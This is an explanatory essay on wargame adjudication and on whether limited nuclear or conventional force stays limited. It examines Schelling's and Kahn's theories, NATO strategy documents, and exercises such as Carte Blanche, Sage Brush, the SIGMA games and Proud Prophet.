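# Whether limited uses of force stay limited in wargames: the views, the umpires and the record

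## Wargames, umpires and what it means for force to stay limited

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people, or programs standing in for them, make decisions that affect what happens next. Prussian officers played an early version, the Kriegsspiel, in the early nineteenth century, and armed forces, ministries and universities have since used wargames to train staffs, try out plans and think about wars that have not happened. In many of these games, one side, by custom called Blue, fires a single small weapon. It might fire a low-yield nuclear shell at a bridge, for example, and send a message that no more will follow if the other side halts. What happens next may depend on the people playing the other side, Red, on an umpire, or on a line in a script written months earlier. That decision determines whether the war in the game stays small, and it shapes much of the after-action report,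 the organisers' written account of what happened and what they concluded. Writers on nuclear strategy have drawn opposite lessons from such games, and anyone weighing those lessons needs to know who or what made the decision.

### From an order to a new situation

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three things that every wargame needs: players who make decisions, friction that makes the decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. The handbook says the players should preferably be human, and it favors the term "computer-assisted analysis" when an automated system makes the decisions. Researchers who use language models as players still call the result a wargame, and that wider usage is more convenient. A wargame also involves a sponsor with a problem to solve, a designer, analysts, and the umpires or control team, who run the game,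 rule on the results of moves and often play every actor that has no team of its own. The opposing force, Red, may or may not have its own team. The handbook notes that in many games the director partly or wholly controls Red so that the game meets its objectives.

In the example of the shell at the bridge, Blue's players debate what to do and write an order giving the weapon, the target, the time and the accompanying message. The umpires then decide the outcome, a step called adjudication, which involves both a physical and a political judgement. The physical judgement covers whether the shell arrived, whether the bridge is down and how many of Red's vehicles were near it. The umpires can look that up in a combat table, perhaps with a roll of the dice. The political judgement is what Red's leaders think the shot means and what they order in reply. Nobody can derive a table for that from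 past cases, since no two states have ever exchanged nuclear fire. If Red has a team, the team chooses its response after getting a report from the umpires, which may be late or incomplete; otherwise the umpires choose for Red. The umpires then move the clock forward and write up the new situation as each side would see it, and Blue begins its next move from there.

Umpires can decide outcomes by fixed rules or models (rigid adjudication), by their own judgement (free adjudication) or by a mix of the two. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, published by CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, sorts the methods by how much the referees and the game system each contribute to a ruling. Under the definition of free adjudication that the Naval Postgraduate School uses, an umpire listens to two opposing courses of action and uses precedent, experience, debate and his own judgement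 to decide which will prevail, without any rules for battles. Such rulings are hard to repeat, and Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) complain in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that games which rely on a control team's rulings let in bias and prevent exact replication. The game they built gives each action a defined cost and effect.

A difficulty with fixed rules is that the designer makes the umpire's judgements in advance, and the players may never see them. OpAnalytics similarly compares combat simulation software to the old rigid Kriegsspiel, with the algorithms and data hidden from the players behind a screen.

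### Kinds of game

In a seminar game, a facilitator leads a discussion of what each side would do and what would probably follow. There is no formal adjudication, so the result of Blue's shot is roughly whatever the participants will accept. In a command-post exercise, real headquarters staffs work over their real communications, but the troops they command exist only on maps or in a computer. In a field exercise, the troops, vehicles and aircraft actually move, and umpires travel with them to declare losses. A computer simulation calculates the fighting from a model. Umpires can use it to work out results in a game with human players, or it can run by itself thousands of times.

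A wargame's purpose tends to determine its format. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French joint doctrine centre, recommends rigid simulations for testing concepts and plans. It recommends role-play, seminars and matrix games (in which players debate how likely an action is to succeed) for studying decision-making and cooperation. If organisers follow that advice, they will study whether leaders would escalate mostly through the games with the fewest fixed rules about what happens after a move.

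The distinction between free play and scripted exercises matters more for interpreting the record. Players' choices determine what happens in free play, whereas organisers fix the main events of a scripted exercise beforehand. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns against confusing exercises, which generally evaluate how well people follow plans and procedures, with wargames, which encourage them to decide for themselves. If a headquarters wants to practise the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons, the script has to include a release, whatever the staff would have chosen. The exercise may show a good deal about message formats and delays, but it is not evidence that leaders would have fired the weapons. Many games fall between the two types, because a control team can add scripted incidents to otherwise free play.

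### Limits, thresholds and ladders

A limited use of force is an attack that one side deliberately restricts in weapon, number, target or area, and that it wants the other side to see as restricted. Getting the other side to see the restriction causes most of the trouble. NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968) defined limited aggression as armed attack with voluntary restrictions on the objective, the area, the weapons and the forces. It added that its definitions did not prejudge the nature or scale of NATO's response, so a war would stay limited only if both sides showed restraint.

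Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict (vertical escalation) or its spread to new places or parties (horizontal escalation). A threshold is a line that both sides could recognise, such as the first use of nuclear weapons, and crossing it changes what each side expects next.

The standard explanation of why recognition matters so much comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) starts from bargaining. Two parties would each rather concede something than end with no agreement, and each knows this about the other, so neither has an obvious reason to stand firm at one point rather than the next. But some points stand out. A bargainer who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, while one who comes down to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding. Troops who fall back to a river can assume the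 enemy expects them to make a stand there. If a stopping point is conspicuous enough, each side can count on the other having noticed it, and they can settle on it without communicating.

Schelling thought limits in war worked this way. "No gas" held through the Second World War because it was simple; "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea the belligerents had the plain difference between atomic weapons and everything else, and he judged that a tacit limit on the size or targets of atomic weapons would have been much harder to keep. He also proposed a test in which a group of people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and are paid only if all their answers match. He predicted that anyone who wrote down an elaborate limit would match few others or none. He claimed only that the exercise gives "simple" and "obvious" an objective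 meaning, not that it would prove which limits are stable. In his Nobel lecture, reposted as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, he pointed out that by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with less yield than the largest conventional explosives, but that convention still set them apart.

Two of Schelling's conclusions apply to the shell at the bridge. The first is that the main inhibition on nuclear use in limited wars may disappear with the first use, so a side that crosses the line once for convenience cannot rely on it in the next war. The second is that after the shot the two sides are in two contests, the original one and a new one over what role nuclear weapons will play and who will dominate in it. Red's reply may then have very little to do with the bridge. Schelling acknowledged that his analysis shows where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement but gives no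 strong sense of how probable one is.

Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, the American defence research institute, described escalation as a ladder. In *On Escalation* (1965) he set out 44 rungs, from "ostensible crisis" up to "spasm or insensate war", in seven groups separated by thresholds. He meant the ladder as a metaphor, and allowed that states could skip rungs or climb down. One of the thresholds is the first use of nuclear weapons, and above it are two dozen rungs on which a war might pause. Schelling's account suggests fewer places to pause after first nuclear use, because a step is useful only if the enemy can tell it from the one above, and most differences of degree are not distinct enough for that.

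### How NATO came to plan for small nuclear weapons

Many of the games in the record concern a war in Europe in which NATO fires tactical nuclear weapons, meaning weapons for use on or near a battlefield, as opposed to strategic ones aimed at the enemy's homeland. The alliance came to that plan partly through money. Gregory Pedlow, who edited the collection of strategy papers that NATO released in 1997, recounts that ministers meeting in Lisbon in February 1952 set a goal of 96 divisions by 1954, counting those that would need up to 90 days to mobilise. The members could not afford it, financially or politically. In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as being as available for use as any others, and pressed its allies to build them into the common strategy. (One American general had warned that summer that nuclear war would take more troops,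 because of the casualties. The alliance soon had a new supreme commander, and a new study.)

The outcome was NATO's *Decision on M.C. 48* (1954). The Military Committee, made up of the member states' chiefs of staff, judged that Soviet ground forces outnumbered NATO's by at least two to one. It thought a Soviet attack without atomic weapons was a remote possibility, but believed that even then NATO could not prevent Europe from being overrun unless it used its own atomic weapons at once, "both strategically and tactically". It warned that a delay of hours could be fatal. The committee therefore asked for authority to plan on the assumption that atomic weapons would be used from the outset, and it expected an opening exchange of about thirty days or less in which each side would use much of its stockpile. Ministers approved the paper that December but reserved for their governments the decision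 to carry out such plans. An exercise that rehearses such a plan has first use built in, so it cannot test whether the players would keep force limited. In its next strategic concept, in 1957, the alliance accepted that conventional forces might deal with raids and local incidents, but denied that there was any concept of limited war with the Soviets. NATO's records show that the Dutch representative found this denial "too categorical" but gave way.

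Ten years later the allies did adopt something close to a concept of limited war. MC 14/3 has three types of response. Direct defence means defeating the attack at the level at which the enemy chose to fight. Deliberate escalation means deliberately raising, and "where possible controlling", the scope and intensity of combat until the cost and risk to the attacker outweigh what he wants. General nuclear response means massive strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities. These are often called stages, since the planners intended to use direct defence against anything short of a major nuclear attack, escalate if that failed, and turn to the general response if the enemy struck massively first. But direct defence could also include nuclear weapons if their use was authorised, so the nuclear threshold was not simply the line between direct defence and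 deliberate escalation. MC 14/3's examples of escalatory steps run from opening another front, through nuclear weapons for defence and denial and a demonstrative shot, to selective strikes on interdiction targets and then on other military targets.

For the strategy to work, NATO's leaders had to believe they could control what followed the use of a small nuclear weapon, or they would never fire one. The Warsaw Pact had to fear that nobody could control it, because the threat of escalation was the main deterrent to anything short of full nuclear attack. The planners conceded that nuclear use against a limited attack might increase the risk of escalation, but they didn't say by how much. A serious wargame of deliberate escalation has to include an assumption about the size of that increase.

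### Where a containment assumption can enter

A containment assumption is any scenario line, rule or ruling that determines in advance that a use of force or an incident will not spread. It can enter a game in four places.

Four parts of a wargame can determine whether force stays limited: the scenario, the option menu, adjudication and the stopping rule. The scenario's background paper may describe a Red leadership that wants a way out, or a crisis that involves only two countries. If Red's players must choose from a menu that has no strike on Blue's homeland, they cannot attack it. In adjudication, umpires playing Red may have agreed among themselves that Red will not answer in kind. The stopping rule ends the game at a set date, number of moves or level of destruction, for example. Schelling, writing about abstract bargaining games and not about wargames, showed why the ending matters.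 If a bell ends the game at midnight, there is a last moment at which one player can make an offer, and the other player cannot respond to it. Similarly, if a wargame ends on a move in which Blue fires a nuclear weapon, the record will show a limited use that stayed limited, because Red had no turn in which to respond.

The opposite assumption, that any nuclear use spreads, can appear just as easily in all four places. The section "How umpires, scripts and stopping rules decide the outcome" covers how often either assumption has decided the result of actual games.

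### Four views of the record

One view is that battlefield nuclear weapons destroy too much for a war fought with them to count as limited, whatever the two sides intend. A second is that the side under attack will not recognise the limit, or will not trust it. A third is that limits can hold after first use. Bernard Brodie went further in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, a RAND memorandum, and suggested that using tactical nuclear weapons, or threatening to, may often check the expansion of a war. A fourth view is that players mostly stop short of using nuclear weapons at all. An organiser of early crisis games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he had expected it to be easy to escalate to the brink of nuclear war, but that the wars in the games rarely came close to any nuclear use.

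These views do not all answer the same question. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, separates a state's reasons for not using nuclear weapons in a conventional war from its reasons for keeping a nuclear war limited, and the record should be divided the same way. Restraint before first nuclear use is compatible with any of the other three views, since players may well hold back because they expect the worst once nuclear weapons are used. Those who stress destruction and those who stress perception disagree about what could keep a nuclear war limited. Using fewer and smaller weapons would partly address the worry about damage, but it would not help an enemy tell a small strike from the start of a large one. Whether Red would read a limited strike correctly is also the main dispute between the perception view and Brodie's side, and a game can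 provide evidence on it only if the Red team is free to misread the strike. If players do usually hold back, free play will produce few first nuclear strikes to study, and organisers who want one will have to script it.

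## The view that battlefield nuclear weapons destroy too much to stay limited

An army that expects nuclear attack spreads out. Each weapon then hits fewer soldiers, so the other side needs more weapons for the same military effect, and in central Europe the ground between the soldiers is full of towns. People who think a nuclear war there could not stay limited have usually started from these facts. They argue that stopping an offensive would take enough weapons to wreck the country being defended, even if the weapons were aimed only at military targets.

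Eighteen West German nuclear scientists made part of this case in a declaration of April 1957, which the protest-movement history *Die Kampagne "Kampf dem Atomtod"* reprints. They wrote that a single tactical bomb or shell had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that people called such weapons small only by comparison with hydrogen bombs. A week earlier the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had told reporters that tactical weapons were nothing more than a further development of artillery. West Germans already had an estimate of what a few hundred such weapons would do to them.

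### Carte Blanche

The estimate came from Carte Blanche, an exercise that NATO's air forces held in late June 1955, half a year after ministers had approved MC 48. The organisers wanted to show that tactical atomic weapons could knock out enemy bases and communications, so they built nuclear use into the exercise from the start. According to The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into How a Nuclear War Would Be Hell* (2019), American, Canadian and French forces played Southland, which stood for NATO and had its headquarters at Trier. Belgian, British and Dutch forces played Northland, the Soviet attacker, from Mönchengladbach. The two sides had about 2,500 aircraft, with slightly more for Northland, and flew over 12,000 sorties in six days. Referees told the people at an air base when a simulated nuclear bomb had hit, how far away it had landed and what damage it had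 done.

By the end the two sides had used 335 simulated weapons, 268 of them on West German soil, and officials put German losses at 1.7 million dead and 3.5 million wounded. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* divided the 335 by the side they hit, with 171 falling on the defender and 164 on the attacker. The two counts are probably compatible, because both sides had their headquarters in West German towns and bombs that fell on either side could fall on Germany.

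Other figures are harder to reconcile. *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance* (Blackwell 2020), a study of Cold War exercises for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, gives only 33 bombs and an estimated one million dead and wounded. The 33 may be a mistake for 335, but Blackwell's casualty total is also lower. NCAP, a British archive of aerial photographs, gives about 3,000 aircraft, 300 bombs in two days and 4.5 million civilian casualties.

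None of these writers explains how officials estimated the number of deaths, or whether they included later deaths from fallout. The usual figures imply about 6,300 deaths per weapon on German soil. That is far below the toll at Hiroshima and would fit strikes mainly on airfields and troops, but it doesn't show whether the total includes fallout deaths. The 1.7 million is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

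Air Commodore Peter Wykeham-Barnes, a senior British officer on NATO's air staff, told the press that tactical nuclear war favoured the aggressor. He also said that an all-out atomic war would leave no winners, no losers "and little left to assess".

Accounts of the German reaction differ too. The National Interest reports that the public was frightened and outraged, and that polls showed growing opposition to nuclear weapons. According to the German history, the exercise drew surprisingly little public response despite the press coverage. Both may be right, since people can tell pollsters they are afraid without protesting.

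Erich Ollenhauer, who led the opposition Social Democrats, pointed out that the exercise ended on the same day that the Bundestag sent West Germany's first defence bill to committee. His colleague Fritz Erler read out the bomb counts and said that security was about the only thing the government would not achieve with these forces. Adenauer promised his coalition a review of the planned army in light of atomic war. His party still won a clear majority in 1957. Mass protest came only in 1958, over nuclear arms for the West German forces, and 150,000 people attended one rally in Hamburg. Within NATO, the exercise led the West German government to press for a greater say in nuclear strategy, which it later got through the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group.

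### Sage Brush

A few months after Carte Blanche, the US Army practised atomic war on the ground in Exercise Sage Brush. The exercise ran in Louisiana from 31 October to 15 December 1955 with 110,000 soldiers and 30,000 airmen, according to *Exercise Sage Brush* by the local historian Robertson. A provisional field army built around the 1st Armored and 3rd Infantry Divisions faced an aggressor force with the 4th Armored and 82nd Airborne. The manoeuvres opened with a simulated atomic bomb at Fort Polk.

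*Battlefield Nuclear Weapons and Tactical Gridlock in Europe* (Cannon, 1988), a monograph by a US Army major, reports that the two forces in the exercise fired simulated nuclear weapons at each other with a total yield of over 19,000 kilotons, more than a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The weapons ranged from 2-kiloton demolition charges to Air Force bombs of up to 500 kilotons. The assessed damage was 20,000 casualties and 2,700 destroyed vehicles, and the results indicated that large-scale nuclear use "could make maneuver impossible". General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, thought that in a real war, with about fifty nuclear weapons used against the ground forces, the Army would probably have stopped being a coherent fighting force within days.

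The assessed casualties were about one in seven of those taking part, which is severe but not the collapse that Taylor described. His remark was a judgement about a hypothetical war. Robertson also describes troops having trouble moving because of miles-long traffic jams, torrential rain and ruined roads, which had nothing to do with atomic weapons.

Writers often add that the umpires declared that life in Louisiana had "ceased to exist", or ruled that no purely tactical nuclear war was possible. Neither Cannon nor Robertson mentions either ruling, so both should count as unconfirmed. The second, if genuine, would matter a good deal because it is a claim about escalation, while Cannon reports only damage and movement from Sage Brush.

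### Zuckerman's games

Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had analysed the effects of bombing in the Second World War and became chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, drew a conclusion about escalation from wargames. He described his method in a letter that Mottram (1984), in *Soviet Fears of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, passed to Margaret Thatcher's office after she had asked to see old studies of how a nuclear war would begin. Two divisional commanders, both with nuclear weapons to use, played against each other. Each worked with his team in separate quarters, with large relief models of hundreds of square miles of terrain, and began with limited intelligence about the other's positions. As they moved troops and armour, staff reported the moves to an umpires' room, where a map showed both sides' actual positions from minute to minute.

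This design was better than most for finding out how many weapons a battle would use, because Red was a real opponent who could fire back. When Zuckerman asked for the reports years later, nobody knew where they were. Only his own account and the figures that he and others took from the games remain.

At a meeting of NATO commanders in the early 1960s, a speaker (unnamed by Cannon, but probably Zuckerman) summarised a number of wargames. In a nuclear battle on NATO territory, the two sides would set off between 200 and 250 weapons, averaging 20 kilotons, in a few days and in an area no larger than 50 miles by 30, or one explosion for every six to eight square miles. The speaker thought that any continuing battle between the armies would then be meaningless.

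A United Nations study, which Zuckerman helped to write and Mottram also enclosed, drew on "an extensive series" of wargames about Europe. It concluded that if both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, they would use hundreds and not tens. It then calculated the damage to a battle area 250 kilometres wide and 50 deep, chosen because it had no large towns. With 100 weapons averaging 30 kilotons, about a tenth of the area would be devastated and a quarter severely damaged. With 200 weapons, a fifth would be devastated. With 400, a third would be devastated and the rest severely damaged. The devastated shares are roughly what geometry gives if each weapon flattens 12 or 13 square kilometres and the circles overlap at random, so the games mattered mainly for the number of weapons.

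The group estimated casualties for another game, in which the two sides fired between 500 and 1,000 weapons, with a combined yield of 20 to 25 megatons, at military targets only, in an area of 25,000 square kilometres. If the weapons burst in the air, about 3.5 million people would lose their homes, and at least half of them would die or suffer serious injury. If the weapons burst on the ground, 1.5 million people would lose their homes, but 1.5 million would also receive lethal doses of radiation and another 5 million would receive lower but still considerable doses. The lack of information about fallout in the Carte Blanche figures is a real gap because the height of the explosions changes both the number of casualties and their causes.

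The weapons would also be used beyond the battlefield, because armies attack the railways, airfields and depots behind the front, which planners call interdiction targets. The UN group considered a single bomb dropped on a railway town of 70,000 people and burst at ground level to block the lines. A 20-kiloton bomb would kill about a quarter of the inhabitants and a 100-kiloton bomb about half. Most transport centres are towns, so the group thought that a programme of such attacks would have much the same effects as a strategic exchange.

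Zuckerman concluded from this that escalation would follow. The archive's summary of *Propositions on the Concept of Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (Zuckerman, 1962) lists "the inevitability of an escalation to all-out war" if armies use nuclear weapons in the field. Zuckerman later described the play to WGBH. One side fires six nuclear shells or drops a few bombs, the Russians reply in kind, and soon the whole region is devastated. At that point, he said, the operation "would grind to a halt or escalate".

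### From damage to escalation

The games as Zuckerman described them could not show which of those two endings would follow, because his players were divisional commanders with a battle to win. A divisional commander does not decide whether to strike Moscow or London, and Zuckerman's letter mentions nobody who played the governments that would. The commanders' play could show how fast a battle uses up weapons and what it leaves behind. The conclusion that all-out war would follow also depends on a premise about what political leaders do when they see the result, and Zuckerman had to supply that premise himself.

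He did give reasons for it. Nobody has experience of nuclear battle, and armies don't have teams of physicists on hand to establish whether the weapon that just exploded was 5 kilotons or 100. The troops report that the enemy has gone nuclear, and their side replies with something bigger, until "kilotons become megatons". These reasons may be good, but they concern fear and misreading, and would apply even if the opening shots had killed very few people. They support a different view, that the other side will not recognise the limit.

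The UN group held that where armies were fighting with nuclear weapons, escalation from tactical to strategic war could have no meaning, since the inhabitants would already have suffered what a strategic attack would do to them. This is hard to dispute for the battle zone, but it is consistent with a war that stays there. A government in Washington or Moscow would see an enormous difference between a ruined Germany and a ruined homeland, and might go to great lengths to keep the war from its own territory. Zuckerman knew this. He told WGBH that Europeans feared the Americans would stay out, and wanted the United States tied to them so that it would be as exposed to Russian attack as they were. They would have had little need for that tie if they had been sure that escalation was inevitable.

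Heavy damage could also push leaders towards stopping. The UN group itself asked whether the chaos might halt all military operations, and left the question open. Henry Kissinger, then an academic, read Carte Blanche as showing that the power of nuclear weapons inhibits their use unless a doctrine offers alternatives less stark than total devastation, so he took the casualty figures as a reason to look for limited options. Brodie argued that the Soviets knew as well as the Americans how catastrophic general war would be, and pointed to their reluctance to push too hard over Berlin and their haste in backing down over Cuba. This doesn't prove that they would have stopped after a few hundred explosions in Germany, but it does mean that a high casualty estimate is consistent with either escalation or restraint.

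Soviet exercises are better evidence for Zuckerman's conclusion than damage tables, because they bear directly on Red's intentions. In exercise Tuman, in May 1961, Soviet forces launched simulated strikes with 460 medium-range missiles and 108 intercontinental ones before their troops crossed the Rhine. Blackwell reports that during the 1960s American intelligence saw the Warsaw Pact cross the nuclear threshold in its exercises at the same point that NATO did, most often within two days of the start of fighting. Yet these exercises were mostly scripted, and each side's scripts influenced the other's. Soviet planners had formed their belief in rapid escalation partly by watching what NATO regularly did in its own exercises.

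The Soviet exercises also show how much organisers' assumptions can change the estimated damage. In the staff exercise Buria, held a month after Tuman, they assumed that NATO's nuclear strikes on six Soviet regiments destroyed only seven companies, forty tanks and one missile launcher. They also assumed that Soviet strikes devastated NATO's units but barely harmed civilians. A staff officer who believed those rulings would have had no reason to think the damage was too great for nuclear use to stay limited.

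### Fewer and smaller weapons

A common objection to Zuckerman's figures is that they assume bombs and shells of around 20 or 30 kilotons, when American laboratories were developing warheads of less than one kiloton from the mid-1950s. According to Cannon, blast and heat cause most of the deaths above about 3 kilotons, while below that the main cause is the brief burst of radiation from the explosion. A warhead that small can disable a tank crew without flattening the next village, and its fallout hazard is also smaller.

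Lower-yield weapons reduce the destruction only if the number fired does not rise to make up for the lower yield. By the usual scaling rule, the area that blast wrecks grows with the two-thirds power of yield, so a half-kiloton shell wrecks about a fifteenth of the area that a 30-kiloton bomb does. Sixty such shells have the same total yield as the bomb but would wreck about four times as much ground. To do less harm than the bomb, an army would have to fire fewer than about fifteen shells or aim them where few civilians live.

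Using very few weapons raises the question of whether they would achieve anything. In the 1954 exercise Battle Royal, NATO simulated firing just ten atomic shells at a Soviet tank division. Blackwell recounts that East German military intelligence studied the exercise and concluded that an army with enough nuclear weapons but too few troops could not repel a larger army with fewer nuclear weapons. Communist officers had good reason to like that conclusion, but it also follows from the argument from damage when only a few weapons are used.

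In April 1963 a study group under the American Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) studied the effects of smaller yields. Its scenario was a large conventional attack on western Europe in 1967, in which NATO replied with tactical nuclear weapons and the Soviets retaliated. The group analysed a major battle in part of the US Seventh Army's sector. If both sides confined their nuclear fire to the area where the armies were in contact, along the whole central front, the group expected about 700,000 civilian casualties, including 400,000 dead. When it extended the attacks to other targets in western Europe, the figure rose to about 4.4 million, including 2.6 million dead. Small-yield weapons caused only a small fraction of the civilian casualties, even when the armies used them in greater numbers, and weapons below a kiloton caused almost negligible casualties by comparison.

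Casualties differ by a factor of six between two versions of the same battle, and they depend more on whether the two sides attack fixed targets behind the front than on the fighting at the front. Whether 700,000 casualties in a day's battle counts as limited depends on what that figure is compared with. The study group found its totals far lower than estimates for general war, in which western European deaths ran from 5 million to 99 million, but Erler would presumably have made a different comparison.

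The Max Planck Institute studied a nuclear war's effects on West Germany in 1971 and concluded, in Cannon's summary, that over 10 million people could die if NATO fired a tenth of its battlefield weapons and spared densely populated areas. That figure left out Soviet weapons. The UN group doubted that "clean" low-yield weapons would help, because blast had caused most of the destruction in its studies and fallout had caused little of it.

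The low figures also depend on restraint by Red, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff group largely assumed. The group supposed that neither side would attack the American or Soviet homeland, and that the Soviets wanted to capture western Europe more or less intact and would therefore limit civilian damage. It acknowledged that this last point was open to question, and that NATO's forces could not expect to survive an attack with large numbers of megaton weapons. Carl Kaysen, an adviser to President Kennedy, had asked whether the Soviets would answer small weapons with whatever size they needed to win. The group replied that they would be able to, and that whether the threat of retaliation would deter them was "a matter of speculative judgment". Cannon, preparing his own wargame in 1988, assumed larger Soviet yields because Soviet missiles and guns were less accurate than NATO's and needed bigger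 warheads to do the same job.

In the 1963 study, the nuclear battle lasted one day and ended in stalemate, with the Soviet advance halted. The group thought the pause would let both sides consider alternatives to renewed attacks, but did not play the next day.

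## The view that the other side will not recognise the limit

Kaysen asked whether the Soviets would answer small weapons with small ones. Many sceptics of limited nuclear war think they would not. They argue that a limited use of force stays limited only if the opponent sees the limit, believes it and prefers to match it, an argument that has little to do with damage.

In the example of the shell at the bridge, Red's army headquarters first hears from a damaged regiment that something nuclear has exploded, perhaps with a guess at the size. Someone has to work out that Blue fired a single shell rather than the first of forty. Blue's message then has to reach people with the authority to act on it, and they have to trust a government that has just used a nuclear weapon on their troops. The message is hard to believe in any case, because Red has to accept both that Blue will stop now and that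 Blue will go much further if Red does not stop. Even if Red's leaders understand all of this, they may still decide to press on, or to destroy Blue's remaining weapons while they can.

Red may answer a limited strike by Blue with much greater force because it misread the strike, or because it read the strike correctly and saw an opportunity. These failures look much the same in the record of a game, but better communications could help only with the first.

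### Limited bombing in the SIGMA games

In two conventional games of 1964, Red saw the limit and declined to match it. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff ran SIGMA I in April and SIGMA II in September, while President Johnson's advisers were considering graduated pressure on North Vietnam. Under this plan, American aircraft would bomb a few targets, then more, pausing between steps to give Hanoi time to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Officials and officers played the United States, and Americans who knew the region played the communist side. The teams met separately and wrote down their moves, and a control group worked out the results and gave each team a new situation. The players in SIGMA II included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff.

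Red did not back down in either game. Its players absorbed the air attacks and put more men into the South, where bombing the North made least difference. Blue drifted towards a large ground war that the bombing was supposed to make unnecessary.

Red's players easily saw that the bombing was limited, as Blue had intended, but they had no reason to accept a limit on the ground in return for one in the air. Blue had assumed Hanoi would decide that the pain of the next step outweighed the value of the insurgency. Red's players made the same comparison and decided that the insurgency was worth the pain.

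Unlike the nuclear games, SIGMA can be compared with a real war. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, and North Vietnam sent more and more regular troops south over the next three years. Hanoi had started sending regular regiments in late 1964, however, so the bombing cannot have been the original cause, which makes the match less impressive. Still, the American players got the direction of Hanoi's policy right without being able to consult its government.

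### Proud Prophet

The best-known game on the nuclear version of the question is Proud Prophet, which the US Defense Department ran in June 1983 with more than 200 participants. The idea came from Schelling, according to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal, War Room. He had wanted to hold a superpower crisis game during Kennedy's presidency, but Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling discussed the idea with Caspar Weinberger, then defense secretary, and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They wanted to test existing war plans, especially NATO's, under the stress of a crisis. The organisers spent a year and a half on scenarios, rules, a test simulation and a separate game about industrial mobilisation.

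Proud Prophet was a free-play game built on real plans. Blue worked from MC 14/3 and a modified version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. Red's players, who included Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts, used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and General John Vessey, Jones's successor, secretly made Blue's highest decisions. In a war, Weinberger would have advised the president on the same decisions. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who ran a small strategy centre that reported to both men, stood in for Weinberger during the game, and a retired Air Force general stood in for Vessey. Weinberger worried that the players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak would alarm Moscow at a tense time.

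Schelling directed the control team, and nine specialists on it played all the allies and third states. When Blue's players were deciding whether to fire nuclear shells on West German soil, those specialists decided how much Bonn resisted. Real allies could be harder to manage. Blackwell reports that in NATO's command-post exercise WINTEX-89, British forces made a nuclear first strike on Warsaw Pact troops who had invaded West Germany. The West German military leaders taking part were appalled and walked out of the command post.

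Proud Prophet opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn. NATO needed four days to establish who was behind it, and then moved into defensive positions along the whole West German border. Soviet and allied forces attacked soon afterwards. NATO held, though only just in the north. The attackers used chemical weapons on NATO air bases to reduce sorties against Soviet armour. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells.

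Red replied in kind to stop reinforcements from NATO's rear, and the front stabilised. Both sides then used theatre nuclear weapons, which reach well beyond the battlefield, and badly damaged ports, bridges and other infrastructure across western and central Europe, especially in Poland. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other's explanation. They then used strategic weapons against military targets, including the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, and damaged cities in the process. The war also spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. Weinberger finally ordered the general nuclear response, the last of NATO's three types, and War Room puts the dead at half a billion.

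The most telling detail for the perception view is that the hotline did not allow subtler limits in this game. Schelling's simple limits were meant for enemies who could hardly talk to each other, and these two sides had a direct line. It presumably did not help because a side planning a larger strike would have sent the same reassurances.

The pause after the first exchange is harder to reconcile with this view. Both sides had fired small weapons, the breakthrough had stopped, and the war was briefly going as NATO's planners had hoped. Red had evidently recognised the kind of weapon Blue used, since it answered with the same kind. But Blue had fired to stop the breakthrough, while Red fired to cut off the troops coming up behind the line. A Red staff officer could see Red's strike as a proportionate reply, and a Blue officer could see it as a widening of the war.

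Something similar may have happened at Kaliningrad. War Room says the European Soviet Union remained untouched until the final step, but Baltiysk and Kaliningrad were on Soviet soil, in a detached piece of the Russian republic on the Baltic coast. The phrase presumably refers to the Soviet heartland. Blue's players could have regarded the exclave as outside the homeland they were sparing, but Red's players did not have to agree. Blue had the same problem in reverse with Alaska and Hawaii, which are American states.

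Proud Prophet was also a poor test of what happens when one side fires a nuclear shell in an otherwise restrained war. By the time Weinberger gave the order, Red had attacked a capital with a biological agent and air bases with chemical weapons, breaking the limits that Schelling had thought easiest to keep. Each side had plenty of reason to disbelieve the other before the first nuclear explosion.

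### Where the Proud Prophet story comes from

The Defense Department has released the after-action report with the course of play redacted, and the report describes its conclusions as tentative. The official record therefore supports the description of how the organisers set the game up, but gives little support to the story of escalation. War Room took that story mainly from two participants and a journalist. Paul Bracken, who acted as a chronicler of the game, wrote about it in his book *The Second Nuclear Age*. Karber described it in a 2022 interview, and William Langewiesche wrote about it in a 2024 New York Times article.

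Bracken and Karber were in a position to know what happened, but they were recalling events from decades before, and Karber had helped to create the game and had played in it. Langewiesche's article is an independent account only to the extent that he had his own documents or witnesses. These limitations don't make the outline of the story doubtful, but details such as the order of the strikes rest on memory.

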